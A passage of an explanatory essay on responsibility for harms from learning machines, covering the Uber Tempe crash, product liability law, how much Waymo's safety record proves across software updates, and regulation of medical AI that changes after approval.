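Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accept that makers cannot fully predict what a learning robot will do, but deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Control may be necessary for moral blame, but the law has long held people liable for harm they did not control. Parents can be liable for damage done by their children, and factory owners for damage done by their workers. Producers are liable partly on the principle that those who profit from goods should also bear the costs.

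For them, the practical questions are which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to share out the compensation. This is a good answer to the liability part of Matthias's argument, because Uber could pay Herzberg's family without anyone first establishing why the system mislabelled her.

It answers the question of blame less completely, since Marino and Tamburrini concede that sometimes no one is morally responsible. One of their examples, parental liability, also depends on fault. They write that parents are liable in certain circumstances when they fail to provide adequate education, care and supervision, so a careful parent might not be liable. Strict liability for producers is the closer model for a carefully built machine because it does not require fault.

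Matthias's own examples suggest that a lack of blame is sometimes acceptable. He describes a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. A death on a public road is more serious than a lost vehicle, but if everyone took proper care, it is not clear why someone must still be to blame.

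### Four different gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has mixed up four problems. Sometimes no one deserves blame for a harm (a culpability gap). Sometimes the people involved cannot explain to others what they did and why (a moral accountability gap), or public institutions cannot explain themselves to citizens (a public accountability gap). Sometimes people do not recognise or accept a duty to prevent harm (an active responsibility gap).

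The Tempe crash involved all four problems to some degree, but for different reasons. Vasquez was held criminally responsible, but Uber was not. Uber's engineers could explain the rules they had written, but perhaps not the system's labels. The county attorney cleared Uber without giving reasons, although the NTSB later published a thorough account of the crash. The failure of active responsibility seems the most serious. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in that role.

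Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think neither a technical fix nor a new liability rule can close all four gaps alone. They recommend designing systems, and the organisations around them, so that the machine responds to the relevant human reasons and someone involved understands both its capabilities and their own responsibility for it. At Uber, this would have required someone with the authority to object when the company removed the second operator while Volvo's automatic braking was switched off. Better tools for interpreting the network would not have given anyone that authority.

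### Answering for the decision to release

Another reply to Matthias is that the makers of an unpredictable machine still control whether to release it. Suppose a company knows that its cars fail to recognise one pedestrian in 10,000, and it expects them to meet 50,000. It cannot foresee which pedestrians the cars will miss, but it should expect them to miss about five. If it has no other safeguard for those people, it cannot excuse itself by saying that it could not predict each failure.

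Matthias partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". He is right that responsibility for taking a risk differs from responsibility for a particular result. A company that releases a carefully tested vaccine knows that a few people may have a severe reaction, and it is not necessarily to blame when one of them does. It still owes evidence that the benefits justified the risk, honest warnings, and perhaps compensation.

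The reply therefore shifts the question from what the machine did to whether it was reasonable to use it in that way. This seems the right question for the Tempe crash. Uber did not need to predict the sequence of labels to see that one operator was a weak safeguard for a system that could make such mistakes. The reply is weaker when a machine fails in a way that no reasonable test or precaution would have revealed, because there may then be no one who can fairly be blamed.

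### Bystanders who never agreed

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-Learning Robots* (2017), Shannon Vallor and George Bekey point out that pedestrians never agreed to be part of a self-driving car's training. A company can ask its employees and passengers to accept the risk. Vasquez had taken a paid job and completed at least three weeks of training, and the members of the public who took free rides in Uber's cars during earlier tests had chosen to get in, but Herzberg was given no choice.

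Arizona's rules for testing self-driving cars were a weak substitute for the agreement of the people on the road. Pedestrians do not agree to learner drivers either, but society accepts some danger from learners because it needs new drivers, and public rules set conditions for them. When Uber began testing in Arizona, a governor's order allowed it without requiring an application. A new order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, still required no safety review for test cars with a person inside.

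Uber could not have asked every pedestrian for consent, but it clearly imposed more risk than it needed to. When it resumed testing after the crash, it used two operators and a camera system that alerted them when they were inattentive, and it limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. These precautions would have slowed its research in Tempe, where it tested at up to 45 mph, but without them, most of the added risk fell on people who had never agreed to take part. Even a good safety record for self-driving cars today would not show that the risk was fair to Herzberg.

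### How the law is responding

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, takes roughly the approach that Marino and Tamburrini recommended. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. It entered into force in December 2024 but applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

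When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The law therefore treats unpredictability as part of what the manufacturer chose to sell, which is close to the view that releasing a product is itself a choice.

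The directive also addresses how hard it is to prove what went wrong inside a complex machine. Injured people normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Under this rule, a family like Herzberg's would not have to explain why a network had labelled her a bicycle.

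Matthias's problem could arise again under one of the defences. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence should not help a company whose cars mislabel pedestrians, because engineers know that classifiers make such mistakes, but it might help if the kind of failure was entirely new. The directive lets member states remove the defence in some cases. It is also less certain to cover prototypes such as Uber's, since it does not apply to products that have never been placed on the market or put into service.

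California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, and defendants may still present other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. A developer therefore cannot argue that the car acted on its own, but can still argue in a negligence case that no reasonable person would have foreseen the failure. If a court accepts this, the injured person may lose for the reason Matthias described, unless she has a claim that does not require fault.

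## What a robotaxi's safety record proves

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so no operator can step in as Uber's could have in Tempe. By the end of June 2026 these cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas, with far fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. It is less clear what this proves about next year's cars, because Waymo keeps changing both the software and the places where it drives.

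### The record so far

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on its website:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies that Waymo had about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, even though three is a small number.

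Waymo did this analysis itself. Its data on its own crashes come from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, and its data on human drivers' crashes come from police records. Waymo says the journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted an earlier study covering 56.7 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

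Many human crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It does not correct for unreported serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

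A robotaxi's safety record also depends on which crashes are counted. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge because of a routing error and stopped in the right lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touches the Waymo, so it probably omits this one. The rule is reasonable because police data also omit vehicles that nothing touched. But it excludes some of the harm a car can cause by stopping in the wrong place, which Understanding AI considers Waymo's biggest kind of mistake.

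For the same article, a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. According to the article, this is consistent with Waymo's safety claims. The evidence is useful, though Waymo wrote the reports. Analysts cited by Quartz also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand.

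Claims about single crashes also depend on how a human driver is assumed to have behaved. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that in January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6, and that an attentive human, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14. But a careful human might have been driving more slowly outside a school at that hour. NHTSA opened an investigation that covers how the cars behave in school zones.

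### How many clean miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure how often they happen. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Let p be the chance of a fatal crash on any one mile. The chance of completing one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − p, and the chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, the chance of completing 298 miles without a fatal crash would be 5%. A car that does so therefore either has a lower p or has had 1-in-20 luck. Statisticians commonly treat this as enough to reject a p of 1 in 100.

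To find n for any p, set the chance of a clean record to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. Waymo's fleet now drives about 50 million miles every three months.

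Passing this test would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the average human driver. Cars with half the human death rate would also be likely to fail it, with a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the calculation does not apply neatly to its record. The national death rate covers rural highways as well as city streets, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo's history also includes deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports one in Dallas in August 2026. The other car hit the man first, and the crash falls outside the period and the cities in Waymo's comparison, but a count of deaths regardless of fault would have to include it.

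The formula also uses the same p for every mile, which assumes that the roads and the driver stay the same. If p varies, a clean record limits only its average over the miles already driven. Suppose a fleet drove 270 million miles without a death, then switched to new software that was ten times as deadly as the average human driver. There would still be a 58% chance of no deaths in the next 5 million miles, which would extend the clean record to 275 million.

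### Unfamiliar roads

Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026. It was also preparing to drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore. The 271.3-million-mile comparison includes none of these cities.

Across the five cities included, Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so a similar sixth city would probably produce a similar result. But we can't infer from these cities how well the cars will drive on the left in London or through a winter in Denver. A single city can also provide too little data to be conclusive. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Even at the human rate for Atlanta, there would be a 15% chance of no serious crashes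 over that distance.

Conditions can also change on roads the cars already use. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, the company's cars might slow down but fail to stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA said Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while working on a full remedy. A June recall addressed the risk that the cars would enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a perfect result could not have revealed the freeway fault.

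### A fault that came with an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new predictions sometimes triggered this feature after a car had stopped for a school bus. The software wrongly treated the car as being in the way, and the car drove on past the stop arm.

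In September, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo's engineers identified the software fault that month. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault.

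Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by the time of the recall and 23 by late January 2026, and its spokesperson told Blad that some had happened after the fix. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations happened before the August release, that update cannot have caused them all.

One later case had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and prompted a human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that a software repair alone could not have removed the problem,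 since the car's behaviour also depended on remote assistants.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

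The fix may have reduced violations even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If that software had caused ten incidents a month and the fix had halved the rate, the next six months would have produced 30 incidents, compared with 20 before. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. But the fix did not end the violations, and Waymo was mistaken if it thought it would.

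Waymo had driven roughly 100 million miles before the August update, but the fault did not exist yet, so those miles could not have revealed it. Later crash figures could not reveal it either, because the cars were breaking the law without hitting anyone. Video cameras on the buses provided the evidence.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply, and the district was still making the request in January. Waymo's chief safety officer responded to criticism by saying its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. This is a weak answer to a complaint about a known fault, since an average can be excellent while the fault remains. A better argument is that human drivers would replace some of the missing taxis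 and crash more often. Even so, Waymo's later limits on driving in floods and on freeways suggest that a temporary limit near schools would have been practical.

### Russell's chicken and the updated car

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. From the chicken's point of view, the evidence that the man would feed it was strongest on that last morning.

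The story illustrates the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. Past cases never logically guarantee the next one. The fact that predictions from past cases have usually worked doesn't justify them, because expecting them to keep working is itself a prediction from past cases.

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that many machine learning systems depend on two kinds of assumption. One is the "uniformity of nature", the assumption that the world will not change drastically. This is too vague to support any particular forecast, because the future can resemble the past in countless ways. Tomorrow, for example, the sky could still be blue but apples could have no seeds. People therefore also need what Ratti calls "canons of inductive inference", which narrow down which resemblances count. In machine learning,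 these include the choice of data, algorithm and measure of success.

Forecasting from a safety record also requires canons for deciding what the record is evidence about. Waymo's miles could be evidence about its cars in general, about its fifth-generation driving system, or about one software release. Each choice gives a different forecast, and the crash figures alone are not enough to determine which is right. The August 2025 software was on the road for less than three months before the fix replaced it. Even at the fleet's present pace, it would have covered only about 50 million miles in that time. By the 3/p rule, 50 million miles without a death would exclude only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

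Ratti's own ethical concern is with predictions about people. A court that uses software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend bases the estimate on what similar people did in the past. He argues that this treats her future as a repetition of the past and ignores her plans and regrets, so some decisions should not use machine learning at all, however carefully its makers choose the data. He goes too far in equating a forecast with a claim that the future must repeat the past, since a 30% risk leaves plenty of room for someone to change. A judge who believes a defendant's remorse also relies on experience of which remorseful people reoffended. But a defendant can still object that it is unfair to lose her freedom over what other people did. This part of the argument doesn't apply to forecasts of how a robotaxi will drive, because a car has no plans of its own to respect.

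Hume's problem applies equally to robotaxis, human taxi drivers, bridges and tomorrow's sunrise, so it gives no reason to trust a robotaxi less than anything else. A software update raises a more specific doubt. People normally expect a thing to keep behaving as it has because they think it is still the same thing, but after an update they know it has changed in some respects. Human drivers also change, through age or illness, but an update can change the driving of about 3,000 cars within days.

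Russell's chicken is a better analogy for unfamiliar roads than for software updates. The farmer presumably had the same plan all along, and the chicken had seen only part of it, just as driving on dry roads reveals little about how a car will handle a flood. An update is more like the farm getting a new owner. The updated software may be safer, but the old version's record is poor evidence of that.

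### Learning from injuries instead of deaths

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence about a new version well before it has driven 275 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes in 2 million miles, and two or fewer only about 2% of the time. A new version that had two or fewer would therefore very probably be safer than the human average. If the whole fleet used it, it could cover that distance in about four days.

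This makes the problem of updates much less serious for ordinary injuries. A conclusion about deaths, however, requires assuming that injuries and deaths rise and fall together, and Waymo's own figures show that the relationship can vary. In its comparison, about one in 18 of human drivers' injury crashes is serious, but only about one in 60 of Waymo's. A fault that led Waymo's cars into closed construction zones at speed might instead add few crashes but unusually severe ones.

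A change in how well the car drives can also be slow to appear in injury figures. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of those that Understanding AI examined, someone else had run into the Waymo. A new version could therefore make more mistakes without much effect on the total, because the crashes counted are largely the result of other people's mistakes. The miles must also still come from the kinds of road where the new version will be used.

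### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Throwing away the whole record after every update would be unreasonable. If Waymo changes only the voice that greets passengers, its earlier miles say as much about its driving as before. One simple way to express this is to give the old miles a weight w between 0 and 1:

miles that count = new miles + w × old miles

A robotaxi fleet might have driven 5 million new miles and 270 million old ones without a death. If old miles count in full (w = 1), the total is 275 million, enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. If they count for a tenth (w = 0.1), the total is 32 million, which rules out only death rates above about nine times the human rate.

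The answer depends heavily on w, which can't be calculated from the old record. Someone has to judge how similar the two versions are, and a change that looks small to an engineer may have large effects. In August 2025, for example, an old feature sent Waymo's cars past school buses after Waymo had changed the predictions that fed into it. Similarity is even harder to judge for neural networks, where correcting one answer can make another worse.

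A better way to choose w is to run both versions through the same recorded or simulated situations and examine every case where they act differently. If they differ only in how they park, the old miles remain good evidence about how they handle junctions. This assumes that the test includes the situations that matter, and that other road users would respond to the new version as they do in the simulation. Waymo says its driving system undergoes a formal safety review before it is used on public roads. The August software presumably passed such a review, but it was still released with the school bus fault.

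Releasing a new version to a few cars first limits the harm from any faults the tests missed. Waymo installed its school bus fix in stages over 12 days. A small group of cars also takes longer to build up a safety record. Fifty cars driving 200 miles a day each would need 200 days to cover the 2 million miles that the whole fleet can drive in four days.

The larger a change to the driving system, the less of its earlier safety record carries over. Waymo is preparing its sixth-generation system for a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, and began those tests with a specialist on board, which is sensible because part of the system's record comes from earlier versions. The company could also publish crash rates for each major software release alongside those for each city. Outsiders could then check whether performance had stayed steady through earlier updates, which would be the best evidence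 for a high w. Without such figures, they have to rely on Waymo's judgment of which changes are small. Regulators of medical software have tried to govern this kind of judgment with rules for approving changes in advance.

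## Medical software that changes after it is approved

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review before making a significant change. That rule suits a heart valve, whose design stays the same after approval, but it is awkward for software that learns from examples. A network left unchanged may give worse answers as patients and medical practice change, but if the maker retrains it, doctors will be using a different network from the one that passed the tests.

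### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Many American hospitals use an alert from Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, to warn staff that a patient may be developing it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned the alert off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) blames *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital, and a fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

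According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version of the alert was a regression model with fixed weights, not a neural network. It was related to the readable model in the pneumonia project. Dataset shift can harm any model fitted to past patients, even a simple one.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. These figures support the nurses who complained of too many alerts, but the researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had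 cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

### Neural networks tested on later patients

There is better evidence of decay for neural networks. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained networks on patients who entered intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2010. They then tested them on patients from later years, up to 2019. Predictions of sepsis suffered most, with a fall in AUC of up to 0.090. The researchers translated this into results for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alarm for anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%:

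| Training records | Test patients | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A hospital that had relied on the original test would have expected the results in the first row but got those in the second. Retraining on records up to 2016 more than made up for the extra missed case and removed some of the extra false alarms. Guo and colleagues also tried training methods designed to find patterns that stay the same over time, but these did no better overall than ordinary retraining.

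Predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator held up much better, so a regulator can't set one expiry date for all medical networks. The study also used old records instead of following a product in use. Its data gave dates only in three-year blocks, so it's impossible to tell how quickly the decline set in.

Finlayson and colleagues list many causes less dramatic than a pandemic. A hospital may adopt a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, which changes the meaning of a detectable result. The hospital may take over rural clinics and start treating a different population. After a celebrity falls ill, people with few or no symptoms may ask for a check-up.

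Equipment can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system for reading mammograms on 115,973 old images from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the cut-off score. They do not attribute the shift to equipment in their summary, but *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing software and settings varied across 498 British machines. The audit did not measure whether these differences affected any AI system.

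### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA lets makers of medical software plan changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency asks the maker to describe its intended changes, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the original application. The maker can then release the planned changes without applying again for each one.

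Suppose a company sells a network that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays and wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. In its plan, the company would first describe this change and state whether every hospital will receive the same version. It would then explain where the new images will come from, how it will keep test images out of training, and what score the new version must reach. Finally, it would weigh the benefits against risks such as worse results on older scanners. If the retrained version missed the required score, the company could not release it under the plan.

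The company would generally need new approval to go beyond the plan, for example by selling the network as a test for pneumonia too. It would also usually need approval to change the plan, since otherwise it could lower the required score after a disappointing result.

The FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It covers the agency's three main routes to market, and submitting a plan is optional. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the 2024 version extended the guidance from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise changed little from the draft. The guidance does not rule out software that updates automatically or differently at each site, but the maker has to say so in advance and justify it.

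Under such a plan, the regulator approves a procedure for producing future networks before they exist. This is reasonable for changes that resemble earlier ones, such as adding images from another scanner. It gives less protection when the required tests miss what the retraining has damaged, as Waymo's review apparently missed the school bus fault. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, sympathise with critics of the FDA's earlier proposal. In that proposal, the FDA said little about how anyone would monitor the software in practice and suggested that makers might do it themselves. The final plans still leave most of the testing to the maker.

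The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Much medical AI counts as high-risk under the Act as passed in 2024, though lawmakers have since postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. EU rules on medical devices already require monitoring after release, and *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that they assign this job to the manufacturer. An outside auditor might be more independent, but would find it harder to get the necessary technical knowledge.

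The Act also requires makers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A related loop can arise even when the outputs are good. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. The network raises an alarm, doctors give antibiotics, and only five develop it. A new version trained on these records learns that the pattern carries a 5% risk and raises no alarm, so the number of cases rises back towards 40. This is the same problem as with asthma in the pneumonia records, except that here the software has helped to create the misleading data.

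### The same product in two hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow argue that the debate about updates has focused on changes over time, which they call *diachronic evolution*, and neglected differences between copies of the same product, which they call *synchronic variation*. If each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's patients, the copies will gradually diverge. A doctor who works at two hospitals could enter the same symptoms into each hospital's copy and get different diagnoses.

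Local training is already in use in version 2 of Epic's sepsis alert, released in 2022. The alert is a large set of decision trees, not a neural network either, and Epic's customers train it on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and varied widely between institutions. Some of that variation probably comes from the patients, since sepsis may be easier to predict in some hospitals. But a buyer can't assume that another hospital's results will apply to its own copy.

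Synchronic variation makes regulation more expensive, because someone has to monitor every copy. It also raises a question of fairness that an average error rate can hide. Suppose a large hospital treats 9,000 patients a year and a small one treats 1,000. If each hospital's copy learns separately, the error rates are 5% at the large hospital and 12% at the small one, for a total of 450 + 120 = 570 errors a year. If the hospitals share one network, both have an error rate of 7%, for a total of 630 + 70 = 700. Local learning prevents 130 errors a year overall, but it raises the number at the small hospital from 70 to 120.

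The shared network could also be the unfair one if it learned mostly from the large hospital. It might then err on 5% of patients there and 15% at the small one. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a single model for everyone can work well only for the largest group, while a local copy may serve a minority that the original training data neglected. They conclude that preventing variation can favour dominant groups over marginalised ones. Judging by the numbers above, this seems to depend on the case, so a regulator would have to compare error rates for each hospital and patient group under both arrangements.

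One way to keep the copies identical is *federated learning*. Each hospital trains the network on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to be combined. If one hospital's data would raise a weight from 0.30 to 0.36 and another's would raise it to 0.32, a simple average gives both hospitals 0.34. Federated learning requires compatible data and computing equipment, which some hospitals can't afford. Implanted devices would have to send and receive updates, which adds privacy risks and could let hackers interfere with the devices.

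Evidence from Toronto suggests that neither arrangement is always better. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict deaths at seven hospitals. Training on data from all the hospitals helped both academic and community hospitals. The community hospitals gained slightly more from a network first trained only on data from community hospitals, but adding more community hospital data made predictions worse at the academic hospitals.

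Variation also complicates consent. Doctors don't usually have to tell patients what software informed a recommendation, so Hatherley and Sparrow see little problem with a diagnostic aid. They are more worried about software that helps deliver treatment, as in a surgical robot. A patient who returns for a second operation, or has it at another hospital, may face different risks from those she accepted the first time, and the maker may be unable to say what the risks are for that version. A hospital knows when it has installed an update, so it could at least tell the patient and report how the new version has performed, even though patients accept changes in a surgeon's skill without detailed figures.

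### A better model and a worse team

Even a successful update can do harm if doctors have learned to work around the old version's mistakes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites 2019 research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on people who make decisions with a model's help. Through repeated use, people learn when to trust the model. An update can make this knowledge wrong, and the joint performance of person and model then drops sharply until the person adjusts.

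Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients and makes 100 mistakes. A doctor who knows its weak spots catches 80 of them, so 20 remain. An update then reduces the model's mistakes to 70. Of these, 30 are of the familiar kind, and she catches 24. The other 40 concern patients whom the old model would have assessed correctly, so she trusts the model and notices none of them. Together, she and the model now make 6 + 40 = 46 errors, more than twice as many as before, even though the model itself makes fewer mistakes.

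Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The old version got 900 cases right, and the new one gets 860 of those right, so the compatibility score is 860/900, or 95.6%. This is far too low to protect the patients in the example. If n of the 70 mistakes are new, the team makes n + 0.2 × (70 − n) errors. To keep this at 20 or below, n can be at most seven, which requires a score of at least 99.2%. The maker can aim for a higher score when it trains the new version, but Hatherley reports that this tends to reduce the improvement in accuracy. Calculating the score also requires knowing the right answers, and for sepsis there is no universally accepted definition or test.

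The example depends on a very alert doctor. The update makes the team worse only if she catches more than about 43% of the familiar mistakes. If she caught only 25%, the team would make 75 errors with the old model and about 62 with the new one, so the update would help immediately. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, physicians who received wrong advice reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. This suggests that many teams risk less from an update than the team in this example, although the experiment didn't directly measure how well experienced users know a model's weak spots.

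The loss is also temporary if the doctor learns the new weak spots. Once she catches 80% of the 70 mistakes, only 14 errors remain. If learning this takes her 1,000 patients, the update causes 26 extra errors in that time and then prevents six per 1,000 patients, so it takes about 4,300 more patients to make up the loss. If the next update arrived after only 3,000 patients and disrupted her work again, the first would have done more harm than good. Doctors might never have time to learn the faults of a system that changes every week.

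### Why did the answer change?

A doctor could adjust to an update faster if she knew what it had changed. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts cannot explain why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. For example, a doctor may remember that the software recommended one treatment last month and now see it recommend another, not necessarily better, treatment for a patient with the same symptoms.

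Hatherley thinks that ordinary explanations cannot help here because they describe only the current version. This seems too strong. A hospital that kept the old version could run both on the same patient and compare the explanations, or change one entry at a time and see where their advice differs. The comparison would be imperfect because each explanation only approximates what its network does, and busy doctors would have little time for it. But it could help a hospital identify the groups of patients for whom the advice has changed most.

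He also suggests explanations designed to compare two versions, and "update cards" that list changes in a model's performance and limitations. He thinks neither is a full solution, because explanations may make people overconfident and a card's general information may not help a doctor with a particular patient. He concludes that readable models may often be the best choice until something better exists. With an additive model like Caruana's, a hospital could compare the old and new graphs. If retraining had changed the score for asthma from +0.5 to −0.5, a doctor would see it before the update reached any patients.

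Hatherley argues that software changes differ from a colleague's changes of advice because a colleague can answer questions about the change, usually reacts less erratically to small amounts of new information, and affects fewer patients. This is his reply to the objection that human experts change their advice too, often without telling anyone why. He also notes that unexplained changes cause trouble when people make them, as when official advice on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons early in the pandemic and left many doctors confused and distrustful.

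### The choice between freezing and updating

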